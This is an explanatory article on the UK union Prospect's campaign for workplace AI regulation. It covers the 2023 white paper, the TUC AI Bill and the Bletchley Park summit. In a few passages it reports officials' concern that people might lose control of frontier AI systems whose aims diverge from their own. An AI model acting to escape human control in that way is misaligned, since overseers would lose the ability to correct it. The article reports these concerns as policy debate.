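# Prospect union on UK AI regulation, from the 2023 white paper to the Labour government

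## Prospect and the government's 2023 plan for regulating AI

Prospect is a British trade union for engineers, scientists, civil servants, technology staff and creative workers. Since 2023 it has pressed successive UK governments over the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly where employers use it to choose between job applicants or to monitor and manage staff. Its first target was a plan that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published in March 2023. Under the plan, existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own field, and Parliament would pass no new law for the time being. Prospect wants legislation on AI at work. It also wants more worker voice, meaning a say for workers and their unions in employers' and governments' decisions about technology.

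Prospect says it has more than 160,000 members. It was formed in 2001, when the Institution of Professionals, Managers and Specialists merged with the Engineers and Managers Association, and it now negotiates with more than 300 employers in fields such as defence, energy, telecoms and public services. Its Bectu sector represents people in media, entertainment and the creative industries, and its technology sector is growing. On the technology sector's page, *Union for tech workers*, Prospect announced in October 2026 that Nokia staff in the UK had voted to recognise the union, and in November that it had reached an agreement with Google.

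Prospect is a member of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. The TUC sets its own policy on AI, so a TUC position is not automatically Prospect's. Unlike several large unions, Prospect is not affiliated to the Labour Party, which gives affiliated unions votes at its conference. Prospect describes itself as "independent of any political party". Mike Clancy, the general secretary, and Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary at the time of the 2023 plan, have done most of the union's public speaking on AI.

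### How the plan would work

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament on 29 March 2023 and invited comments until 21 June. British governments usually use white papers to set out a policy before acting on it.

The white paper described AI by its adaptivity and autonomy rather than giving a strict legal definition. It called AI adaptive because such systems infer patterns from data and may do things their programmers did not foresee, and autonomous because some make decisions without a person's continuing control. It proposed regulating AI according to its use rather than ranking whole industries or technologies by risk. For example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothes shop would need lighter regulation than a similar one used in medical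 diagnosis.

Five principles would then apply across the economy:

- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably throughout their lives, with continual assessment of the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people whom a system directly affects should be able to find out enough about it to enforce their rights.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
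- Accountability and governance: there should be clear lines of responsibility for a system from its design to its use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

Under this sector-regulator approach, the government would let existing regulators decide what these principles meant in their own fields. The medicines regulator would look at AI in medical devices and the financial regulator at AI in lending, mostly by issuing guidance under powers they already held. Ministers rejected a single AI regulator, saying it would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators.

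The UK government accepted that this arrangement could leave gaps. Some risks fall between two regulators or outside every regulator's remit, and some regulators knew far more about AI than others. It therefore proposed central support functions, which a team inside government would run at first. The team would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new developments and help regulators interpret the principles consistently. It would also advise businesses and the public, help firms bring new products to market, and track other countries' rules.

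The government named trade unions, as an example of civil society organisations, among the groups that the central functions would bring together. This offered unions some say in policy but none in the workplace, since none of the five principles called for employers to consult their staff before introducing an AI system.

The government set out this non-statutory plan in policy and guidance rather than in an Act of Parliament, so it created no new legal duty. An employer who disregarded the fairness principle would break the law only if an existing statute forbade the conduct. The government said its initial approach would "not create new rights or new routes to redress".

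After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", ministers expected to introduce a legal duty requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would have to show that it had taken each principle into account, though it could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers reserved the right to drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. The duty would bind only regulators, so even with it, the 2023 plan would have put no new obligation directly on employers.

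### Why the government chose not to legislate

Donelan's main argument, set out in her foreword, was that legislating too early would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses". The government added that these burdens would fall hardest on small companies, which often cannot afford both to comply with complex rules and to develop products. The great majority of digital technology firms employ fewer than 50 people. Ministers also feared that fixed rules would quickly become outdated and leave the state less able to respond as the technology changed. They cited a review in which Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned that rushed regulation could stifle innovation. They wanted more evidence before deciding what a law should contain.

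The government's case for waiting did not depend on AI being harmless or on regulation always being bad for industry. The government wrote that people would not adopt a technology they did not trust, and that companies had complained of a "patchwork" of overlapping requirements. It also recorded doubts about its preferred approach. Some businesses and regulators thought that non-statutory principles would not be enough, and some regulators said they lacked the legal basis to apply them.

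The argument from uncertainty is most persuasive for large general-purpose models, whose abilities were changing quickly in 2023 and which researchers did not fully understand. It is weaker for many uses of AI at work. Bias in automated recruitment, for example, was a known problem that the white paper itself described. On jobs more broadly, Donelan acknowledged the fear that AI would replace people, and responded that she hoped it would relieve teachers, clinicians and police officers of paperwork.

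### An example: screening job applicants

The UK government used the example of a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which sells a service that shortlists job candidates from their application forms. The government warned that such systems may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely chosen for certain jobs.

No single body was responsible for AI in recruitment as a whole, but three regulators covered parts of it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) oversees equality law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate polices recruitment agencies, so it would have a role if an agency did the screening, but might not if an employer ran the software itself.

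Under the new framework, the government would support and encourage the EHRC and the ICO to work with the inspectorate on joint guidance. That guidance could explain what information a business should provide when it introduces such a system, what checks it should make on suppliers, how it might detect and reduce bias, and how candidates could challenge a result. Ministers did not instruct the regulators to produce the guidance, and a company that ignored it would face no penalty for that alone.

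Existing law already went further than this in some respects. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate in recruitment on grounds such as age, disability, race or sex, whether a manager or a program sorts the candidates. The Act also covers indirect discrimination, in which a rule applied to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. For example, an algorithm that marks down every candidate with a gap in employment may disadvantage women, because more of them have taken time out to care for children. The employer must then show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Public bodies, which employ many Prospect members, must also consider equality in what they do.

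Data protection law added requirements about the process. In 2023 the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 required employers to handle applicants' personal data fairly and tell them how it would be used. Employers could make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only in limited circumstances. The UK GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. An applicant could generally ask for a human to intervene and could contest the outcome. For high-risk processing, employers also had to carry out an impact assessment and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, which gave workers a limited chance to be heard.

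These protections had practical limits. The rule on automated decisions applied only where no human was meaningfully involved, so it did not cover decisions where a recruiter properly reviewed the algorithm's shortlist. Applicants who receive a standard rejection may also not know that a program produced it, which makes it very hard to begin a discrimination claim.

The government's formal reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), gave a second hypothetical recruitment case. An accountancy firm buys a shortlisting tool from a British supplier, which built it on a large model that a foreign company trained on biased employment records. The firm rejects a well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith, and gives her no satisfactory explanation. She brings a discrimination claim, and the investigation finds that the tool discriminates. The accountancy firm would commonly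 be liable, and the supplier would be in limited circumstances. It would be difficult to hold the foreign developer liable, even though the fault began with its model.

Ms Smith therefore has a remedy, but the company best able to correct the model has little legal reason to do so. The government presented this mainly as a "barrier to AI adoption", because liability might deter firms from buying AI. For applicants, the more pressing difficulty is bringing a claim in the first place. More than half of those who answered the consultation question on redress thought the existing routes inadequate, and respondents pointed to the cost of litigation and the difficulty of knowing when an organisation had used AI.

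### The government's response of February 2024

The consultation drew 409 written submissions, or 359 once officials had removed duplicates and blanks. The published results do not clearly show what unions thought, because the UK government grouped them with businesses and trade associations in its breakdown by type of organisation. Its list of respondents includes Equity and the National Union of Journalists but not Prospect. However, the list covers only those who used the online survey, so Prospect may have responded by email.

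Ministers kept the white paper's five principles unchanged, still relied on existing regulators to apply them, and kept the framework non-statutory. Most respondents to the relevant question had favoured a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, and around a third wanted further statutory measures. The government still expected to introduce the duty at some point, but said it would first evaluate whether the duty was necessary.

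The government did put more resources behind the plan. The central functions had begun work within Donelan's department, whose staff on AI policy and safety had grown from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year. A new £10 million fund would help regulators develop expertise and practical tools. The government also asked 14 bodies to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. These included the EHRC, the ICO and the Health and Safety Executive, but not the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, the third regulator in the recruitment example. An equal split of the fund would have given each of the 14 about £700,000, although ministers intended it particularly for regulators with less experience of AI.

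The largest change was the UK government's admission that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country" once understanding of the risks had matured. By then it had hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and its attention had moved towards the most powerful systems. It concluded that regulation by sector might not deal adequately with general-purpose models, because a single flaw in one can affect many industries at once. Binding rules would therefore apply to the small number of companies that develop such models. Officials proposed to identify the models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of what they can do.

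The government set no date for legislation. Ministers would first have to conclude that voluntary commitments and existing powers were not enough, and that new rules would reduce the risks without unduly harming innovation and competition. The rules were not aimed at employers, so the accountancy firm in Ms Smith's case would have had no new duty towards her. The foreign developer might have had to deal with bias in its model, if the model was powerful enough to qualify.

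The government was more direct about work than it had been in 2023. It named workplace surveillance and discrimination in recruitment as risks that AI can create or amplify, and wrote that growth "must not be at the expense of employment rights and protections for workers". It planned to rely largely on existing employment law and the tribunals that enforce it, which ministers considered a strong foundation, and promised updated guidance on AI in recruitment and human resources for spring 2024. Ministers also pointed to £290 million of spending on AI skills and talent since 2018. In bad news for creative workers, such as those in Bectu, a working group of rights holders and AI developers had failed to agree a voluntary code on copyright, and ministers would now lead talks themselves.

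The government proposed to loosen some of the protections its plan relied on. Its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament, would have widened the circumstances in which an organisation could leave a significant decision entirely to a machine. People would have kept the right to some form of explanation, to human intervention and to contest the result. Ministers argued that the existing rules were confusing and discouraged responsible use. The Bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. The plan's passage on preparing workers for AI gave staff and their unions no part in deciding how an employer should use it.

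## What Prospect objected to and the law it wants instead

Prospect had asked for a say in AI policy long before the white paper. When ministers announced a multi-million-pound AI deal with industry in 2018, Prospect welcomed the investment but wanted the government to ensure "that the workforce has a voice". Its complaint in 2023 was much the same. Computer Weekly's *TUC says government is failing to protect workers from AI harms* (2023) reports that Pakes told a TUC conference in April that unions had no seat on the AI Council, which advised ministers, and that the government's AI strategy did not mention them. He compared AI with health and safety, where he credited Britain's good record partly to workers' involvement in managing risk. The comparison also supports the case for legislation, because safety representatives get their powers from statutory regulations rather than employers'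 goodwill.

Prospect does not appear to have published a response to the white paper consultation. The tech workers' branch of the Communication Workers Union did, and accused ministers of underplaying the risks of AI in order to "foster innovation" (UTAW-CWU, 2023). The evidence for Prospect's view comes from what Pakes and Clancy said between April and August 2023, which was mostly about AI at work in general rather than the details of the plan.

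### The manager behind the algorithm

Pakes's central point at the April conference was that an employer is always responsible for how software treats staff. Prospect's *A union voice in AI at work* (2023) quotes him as saying of the algorithms that affect members that "it's a manager using and deploying that algorithm". A union can therefore negotiate over AI as it would over shifts or pay, and an employer cannot blame the software for a decision. The argument has a practical limit, because a manager may be unable to explain or correct a system bought from a supplier, but the manager can still agree to stop using it or to have a person check its results.

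Computer Weekly quoted him saying that regulators "generally don't stand up for workers", because the system rests on market competition, and that creating more regulators of the same kind would fail. This objection to the sector-regulator approach was more basic than a complaint about budgets. It was also too sweeping, since the Health and Safety Executive exists largely to protect people at work.

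On 1 June Clancy said "governance and regulation has lagged behind" the spread of AI, and warned of "sinister surveillance and software supervisors" unless the government set clear rules. Pakes urged ministers to draw up rules with employers and employees at once, before more problems occurred. At the end of August, responding to a House of Commons committee's report on AI, Prospect (2023) said the UK could miss the technology's benefits without "clearer rules to help workers navigate change", including on reskilling and employment protections.

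The government's main argument was that early rules would hold AI back, but Prospect argued in its August statement that the lack of them would. Pakes gave no evidence for this, but there is some evidence that law builds trust. UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government’s hands off approach, survey finds* (2025) reported a survey of more than 3,500 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, in which 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. It is unclear whether greater comfort would lead employers to adopt more AI.

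### What the TUC told the government

The TUC's *Consultation response to AI White Paper*, submitted in June 2023, accepted more of the government's plan than the TUC's public language suggested. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, had called the government's commitments "vague and flimsy" in April, but the response described regulation by context as sensible and supported central monitoring of the framework.

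Prospect's main objection was that principles without legal force would fail. It predicted that technology companies would abandon voluntary frameworks when they got in the way of a product the companies could sell. It also considered the regulators badly under-resourced, and noted that they would need staff who understood employment relations as well as AI. It called the lack of specific provision for the workplace "a serious omission". It thought a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles would be a step in the right direction, but no substitute for new employment rights.

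Prospect also complained that policy neglected workers. Pakes described unions' exclusion from the debate, and in August the union called for employment protections. Its position on legal force was close to the TUC's, as it asked for clear government rules but did not specify in these statements that they must be statutory. Only the TUC raised the shortage of money and staff. The £10 million that ministers allocated to regulators in 2024 partly addressed that shortage, but did not address Pakes's complaint about whose interests regulators serve.

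### The poll of May 2023

Prospect also used polling to support its call for rules. The polling company Opinium questioned more than 1,000 people in May 2023, and Prospect's *Public call for government regulation of generative AI at work* (2023) presented the answers as those of workers. It reported that 58% wanted the government to "set rules around the use of generative AI" so that jobs would be safer, while 12% thought the government should not interfere because the benefits were likely to outweigh the costs. The other 30% chose neither, so Prospect's claim that workers "overwhelmingly" wanted rules is fair when comparing the two groups, but somewhat overstates support across the whole sample.

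The poll also covered monitoring and automated decisions:

| Practice | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable devices that track where workers are | 71% | 15% |
| Cameras that monitor people working at home | 69% | 14% |
| Algorithms, not a person, deciding whom to hire and promote | 62% | 17% |
| Keystroke monitoring of people working at home | 59% | 22% |

These figures do not measure opinion of the white paper, because the reported questions did not mention it. Nor did the questions offer a choice between a new Act and guidance from existing regulators, and someone who wanted the government to "set rules" might have been content with either. The headline question was also about generative AI and job losses, whereas most of Prospect's criticism concerned surveillance and automated management. Respondents who were uncomfortable with a practice may not have wanted a law against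 it.

The poll is more useful on worker voice. About 45% of respondents believed their employer would not involve them in decisions about new technology. More recently, the think tank IPPR reported that half of workers feel they have no say in decisions about AI at work. The TUC has a more direct figure on whether the law should require consultation. In a YouGov poll of 1,451 working adults in April 2024, 69% said employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI.

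### The TUC AI Bill

The TUC published that figure in *The AI Bill project* (2024), its account of how it drafted its own law. The TUC set up a taskforce in September 2023 and commissioned two employment lawyers, Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, to write the text. An advisory committee commented on successive drafts at three meetings. Prospect sat on the committee alongside other unions, the industry body techUK, the personnel managers' institute CIPD and MPs from several parties.

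The TUC stated that the Bill's policy was its own and not that of the committee's members unless they said so. Prospect endorsed the Bill in *AI and tech at work*, which calls on the government to implement it "in full", and the union maintained that demand in 2026.

The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (Allen and Masters, 2024) makes most of the new duties depend on whether an employer uses AI for "high-risk" decisions. A decision is high-risk if it could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker, employee or jobseeker. The Bill presumes that decisions about recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline, dismissal and performance assessment, among other things, are high-risk unless the employer can prove otherwise. Filtering data in a spreadsheet would not count, and neither would using AI to set a bottle factory's monthly output if this did not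 affect anyone's shifts.

Unlike the data protection rule on automated decisions, the Bill covers decisions that AI merely supports as well as those it takes alone.

### How the Bill would apply to a recruitment tool

Under the law Prospect wants, the accountancy firm in the government's 2024 example, which rejected Ms Smith using a biased shortlisting tool, would have had to complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment before using the tool. The assessment would describe the tool's purpose, logic, data and supply chain. The firm would also have had to assess the risks to people's rights under equality, data protection, human rights and health and safety law, and explain how it meant to remove those risks.

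Allen and Masters would require the firm, at least a month before first use, to share the assessment with affected staff, listen to their concerns and discuss changes. It would also have to consult their recognised union separately, or other employee representatives if there was none, "with a view to reaching agreement". The firm could go ahead even if they failed to agree.

The duty to consult would not help Ms Smith much, because it covers workers and employees who may be affected, and she is neither. If a tool screens only outside applicants, the firm could argue that the tool doesn't affect existing staff and so it need not consult anyone. That argument would be weaker if staff also used the tool to apply for promotion.

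Jobseekers would have stronger rights once the tool was running. The firm would have to list the tool, its purpose and the type of data it uses in a register that jobseekers could consult, so a rejected candidate could find out that AI had played a part. But the firm would have three months from first use to make the entry, so early applicants might not find the tool listed.

Ms Smith could ask for a free written explanation of how the decision affected her, and the firm would normally have 28 days to reply. She could also ask for the decision to be reconsidered by a trained person with the power to change it. The firm could refuse a vexatious request of either kind, or refuse if an explanation was not reasonably practicable. Allen and Masters give the example of a man who never saw an online advert for a nursing job because an algorithm had not selected him from over a million users. He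 would not get an explanation, although he could still claim discrimination.

If the firm ignored these duties, Ms Smith could go to an employment tribunal, where the firm would have to show that it had complied. The tribunal could award compensation and recommend changes, such as no longer using a system the firm cannot explain. The Bill leaves the maximum award blank.

Her discrimination claim would also become easier to bring. A claimant must now establish facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination before the employer has to disprove it. Under the Bill, the employer would have to prove from the start that neither the tool nor the people using it had discriminated.

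The drafters balanced this with a new defence. An employer that bought a tool and did not modify it would escape liability if it had audited the tool for discrimination before use and kept proper safeguards in place afterwards. In one of Allen and Masters's examples, a woman complains that software keeps assigning her to inferior projects because of her sex. Her employer cannot explain the software's decisions, but its defence succeeds because it audited the system and reviews the system's effects every year.

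Ms Smith could therefore lose to a careful employer even if the tool had treated her unfairly. The Bill would not prevent claims against others in the supply chain, but a case against a foreign developer would probably remain difficult. In 2023 the TUC asked for everyone in that chain to be liable unless they had taken reasonable steps. The defence gives employers a good reason to audit, but it weakens the claims of people whom an audit fails to protect.

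### Rights for existing staff

A dismissal would be automatically unfair, from an employee's first day, if the main reason for it was unfair reliance on a high-risk AI decision. Allen and Masters describe an employee sacked after six months because software had issued three misconduct warnings. He had asked for a person to reconsider the warnings, but nobody had. Under the law in 2024, he would usually have needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal.

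The TUC's Bill would also ban employers from using emotion recognition technology in high-risk decisions to someone's detriment. This technology infers people's feelings or intentions from their faces, voices or bodies. *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, compares the Bill with the European Union's AI Act, which bans such systems at work and allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Bill's penalty would be mild by comparison, since it relies on individual workers to seek compensation.

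Unions could ask an employer for the data on their members that it uses in AI decisions. The employer would have two months to supply it, anonymised unless members agreed otherwise in writing, and any member could opt out. A union might use the data to check whether software gives women worse shifts or gives older staff lower ratings.

Prospect wants to go further on data than the Bill does. It argues that employers should need workers' agreement to collect any data about them, and that workers should own that data. This would be hard to turn into law because employers must hold some records, such as those for tax and payroll, whether or not staff agree. Consent also offers weak protection to workers who fear the consequences of refusing. The Bill's right of access is narrower but much easier to enforce.

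The right to disconnect is an older Prospect campaign, and the union reports that 66% of workers favour it. Under the Bill, an employer could not require employees to answer messages or do other work outside their normal hours, except in a genuine emergency or under a collective or workforce agreement. A tribunal could award up to a day's pay for each day of breach. The right would apply whether or not AI was involved. *Is the UK’s “pro-innovation” approach to AI regulation sustainable?* (2024), a briefing by CMS, another law firm, describes the right's inclusion in the Bill as slightly incongruous, though it notes that monitoring software and hybrid working have blurred the line between work and home.

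### The case for a statute

Clancy made the union's case for legislation at the Bill's launch in April 2024. Prospect's *TUC launches draft AI Bill to ensure worker voice on AI* (2024) quotes him as saying that UK law was particularly inadequate at "countering management prerogative, unilateral decision making". Management prerogative is an employer's freedom to run the business without its staff's agreement. A discrimination claim can compensate someone after a decision has gone wrong, but gives colleagues no say in whether the employer buys the software.

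His argument follows from what Pakes had said a year earlier. If a manager is behind every algorithm, workers need a way to make that manager discuss it with them, and most private-sector employees have no union that negotiates for them. The Bill would make employers consult elected representatives in such workplaces. Employers would still have the final say, but managers would first have to disclose their plans and defend them. Clancy added that unions would need a new generation of representatives who were confident discussing technology.

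Cost is the most serious objection. CMS foresaw a "substantial (and human) administrative burden", and much of it would recur because employers would have to repeat the risk assessment and consultation every year. Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs at a company and its software rejects 1,900. If one in twenty of those rejected asked for reconsideration, a trained person would have to re-examine 95 applications, each usually within 28 days. Some employers would lose much of the saving that led them to buy the software. Allen and Masters do not estimate the total cost.

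Most of the Bill's provisions would take effect two years after it became law, and ministers could exempt employers with fewer than ten staff from many of the duties. A company of 30 people, the kind of small firm the government worried about in 2023, would not qualify for that exemption.

Ministers' fear that legislation would soon be out of date applies less to this Bill, because it regulates decisions about people, whatever technique produces them. The minister would have to consult at least every two years on whether the definitions needed updating, and could change them with Parliament's approval but without a new Act. Developers could also test new systems under the Information Commissioner's supervision with some of the rules suspended. Employers could more reasonably object that the Bill is vague, because they would have to judge what counts as a "similarly significant" effect or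 a "reasonably practicable" explanation, probably before there was much guidance or case law.

The remaining objection is that existing law already covers these issues. Some businesses told the UK government that new AI measures should not duplicate or contradict rules they already followed. New measures would overlap with the impact assessments that data protection law already requires. The TUC itself acknowledged that existing employment, equality and data protection law offered "important and useful protections".

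It replied that workers struggle to enforce them. The TUC pointed out that the Information Commissioner's Office had decided just 84 matters in a year, while employment tribunals in England and Wales had produced 11,155 judgments. The comparison is loose, since tribunals hear every kind of employment dispute and few of those judgments would have concerned data, but it does suggest that a tribunal is the more familiar route for someone with a grievance against an employer. Duplication looks manageable, as a company could probably cover both assessments in one document. Existing law has no equivalent of the register, and its duty to seek workers' views is weaker.

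## Prospect and the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

The Conservative government announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) explained that ministers wanted to discuss "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. Their main concerns were that someone might use such a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and that people might lose control of a system whose aims did not match their own.

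Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on research. They also backed a report on the science of frontier AI, to be led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments made a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies to test new models before release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do some of that testing. South Korea and France offered to host further summits. No outcome of the summit placed a duty on employers.

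### Prospect's statements before the summit

On 31 August, four days before the government published the summit's objectives, Prospect asked for unions to take part. In the union's response to the Commons committee report, Pakes said the summit would succeed only with "all voices" at the table, "including civic society and unions alongside business".

Sunak explained his priorities at the Royal Society on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He told people not to lose sleep over that possibility, but said leaders had to take it seriously because so many AI developers were warning of it. He would not "rush to regulate", and asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully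 understand". The jobs he spoke about were those that AI would create.

Prospect replied that the speech had left out the harm AI could do to jobs and workplaces, although journalists raised it with Sunak afterwards. In Bectu's *No review of AI legislation can be effective without proper consultation*, Pakes said AI offered "opportunities for better work" but also threatened jobs and could worsen prejudice in recruitment and disciplinary procedures. He wanted ministers to consult unions and affected workers in any review of the law. Sunak's question about writing laws was reasonable for future models, but Pakes was talking about decisions employers have always made, which the law already partly covers.

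On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The unions that signed included Prospect, Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

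The signatories complained that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI. They called it a closed-door event that focused on "remote" existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm included dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants and discredited predictive policing. They asked that the people most exposed to such harms have an "equal seat at the table". The letter was a joint position, and much of it covered subjects Prospect seldom discusses, such as policing and credit.

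### Pakes's argument about extreme and everyday risks

Pakes made his own case at greater length on the summit's opening day, in an interview with Hannah Davenport for Left Foot Forward, a progressive news site. In *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union on the government's 'narrow and restricted' AI*, he called "apocalyptic visions" a convenient way to overlook the AI already changing people's work. He meant software that monitors staff, allocates their tasks and manages them minute by minute, often harming their wellbeing, privacy and rights.

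He also thought that this kind of talk made fewer people feel able to contribute. If everyone expects something like the film *Terminator*, he said, technology seems like something "which only clever people can understand", and "the rest of us don't get a look in". If ministers started instead from people's skills and ambitions, he thought, the public could help plan the change. He feared that government and large technology companies would make the decisions between themselves and consider the effect on ordinary lives last.

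Pakes developed the point about who bears the risk in *Missed opportunity in AI Summit*, an article Progressive Britain published the same week. He wrote that Sunak had described the dangers of AI without saying who would face them. He cited new official survey figures showing that more than 40% of administrative, secretarial, sales and customer service workers thought AI could put their jobs at risk, while a similar share of professionals thought it could make their jobs easier. He argued that protecting workers would mean challenging employers and technology companies, which he considered "harder than speculating on extinction scenarios".

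He nonetheless told Davenport that he was a "tech optimist" and that Britain would not prosper unless its economy adapted. He quoted a saying from the Swedish unions that workers should fear the old machines, not the new ones, presumably because a firm that fails to modernise may not survive. But he objected to change "being done to people".

Pakes cited the United States as an example of a better approach. That week President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, which Pakes praised for covering work and workers as well as other risks and opportunities. Davenport added that American unions had been included in an earlier White House meeting on AI. The comparison of agendas was fair, but the order gave workers less than that comparison might suggest. It told the Department of Labor to write principles and best practices for employers, which private companies could ignore, and President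 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Whether the summit excluded unions

The complaint about unions is accurate. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's list of confirmed organisations, includes 40 companies and industry bodies and 46 academic and civil society organisations, but no trade union. The list includes techUK, a trade association for the industry, but no equivalent body for the industry's workers.

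The government said it was limiting the summit to about 100 people because it wanted a "small and focused discussion". Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, said the venue was small and that he would invite only companies "building the most powerful models", so that others could scrutinise them properly. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that many start-ups and investors had also wanted to attend.

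These reasons explain why most organisations did not attend, but they do not fully explain the absence of unions. Organisers did not apply Clifford's rule strictly, since Sony and Salesforce were on the list as well as techUK. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the final attendance as about 150, so one or two union delegates would hardly have changed the character of the event.

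Prospect's members include scientists, engineers and defence staff. If the government had argued that unions had little to add to a discussion of biological weapons or loss of control, the argument would have been less convincing for Prospect than for most unions. Pakes, however, based his case on the effects of AI at work and did not mention the members' technical expertise.

The broader claim that the summit shut out civil society is weaker. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla both signed the letter and were on the guest list. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which also work on present-day harms, were invited too. The letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" was more accurate than the statement by Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group that the government had "excluded" critical voices. Technology companies did not outnumber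 academics and campaigners, although a head count is a poor measure of influence.

Unions had some opportunities outside the main event. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a companion page to the guest list, describes 24 events that the government and its partners organised beforehand. The partners included techUK, the Royal Society and the Founders Forum, but no union. In one sentence, officials recorded a concern, notably in the creative industries, that even safe AI could affect jobs.

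Work received more attention at the AI Summit Fringe, a series of public events held the same week. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, ran a conference there at which a Communication Workers Union (CWU) representative described how AI was intensifying postal work. Matt Buckley of the CWU's tech workers' branch was therefore wrong to write in *Tech workers say* that neither the summit nor the fringe had included workers' voices.

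At least one minister at the summit shared the unions' view. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, wanted more unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future meetings because AI would change the workplace.

### Whether extreme risk was a deliberate distraction

Beyond complaining about the guest list, Pakes told Davenport that the government was following "a deliberate strategy" to "overlook the nature of work". The government did decide to keep work off the agenda. In its introduction to the summit, it accepted that AI could bring discrimination and "mass automation", but said these were best dealt with by other international bodies and by each country's domestic policy, which in Britain meant the white paper.

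This arrangement was less reasonable than it sounded, because the white paper did little about AI at work. Someone worried about automated dismissal could fairly conclude that the government was not addressing it anywhere.

Pakes offered no direct evidence that ministers talked about catastrophe in order to avoid talking about work. They had decided against new legislation in March, before they announced the summit, and had given their reasons openly, so they did not need extreme risks as an excuse. Pakes also quoted a government scenario paper, published shortly before the summit, that described a possible public backlash by 2030, beginning with people whose work AI had disrupted. Officials trying to hide the issue would probably not have published it. Pakes was also a Labour parliamentary candidate in the run-up to the 2024 election, which gave him a reason to interpret Conservative policy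 in the worst way.

Abeba Birhane, an adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, made a different version of the argument the day before the summit, saying that talk of extinction had no scientific basis and helped companies evade responsibility for harm. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reports her view alongside that of Russ Shaw, head of the industry network London Tech Advocates, who welcomed the focus on future risks because governments tend to get "caught up in the here and now".

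The summit's discussions were more cautious than either side's rhetoric. The roundtable on loss of control concluded that existing models posed no existential risk, but there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. Its chair's notes, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. Companies seeking only to escape regulation would not have welcomed a pause. Concern about extreme risk also seems to have made ministers more willing to legislate, since the binding rules they proposed in February 2024 were for developers of the most powerful models.

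Pakes's argument about expertise was stronger. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon requires specialists, but deciding whether an employer should record its staff's keystrokes does not. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, made a related point after chairing the roundtable on science, saying that AI "needs to be everybody's conversation".

### Sunak's answer on work

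At his press conference after the summit closed, Sunak acknowledged "anxiety" about jobs but told people not to worry, because the government was building a "world-class education system". He described AI as a "co-pilot" that could help almost anybody work better and faster, according to the BBC's *AI summit*. He also said that binding rules on AI would "likely be necessary" in time.

The Institute for the Future of Work replied the next day. Its *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023) argued that AI usually plays the helpful role Sunak described for people who already have well-paid jobs and some control over how they do them, but that employers use it to demand more work in each shift from others. The institute also reported that a voice artist had lost work to AI models trained on recordings from casting sessions, without the artist's consent or proper payment. Bectu's members in film and broadcasting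 face similar risks.

Better education would help with reskilling, which Prospect had asked for in August. But it would not help a well-trained employee whose manager relies on monitoring software, or an applicant whom a biased program rejects.

### Regulating severe and everyday risks together

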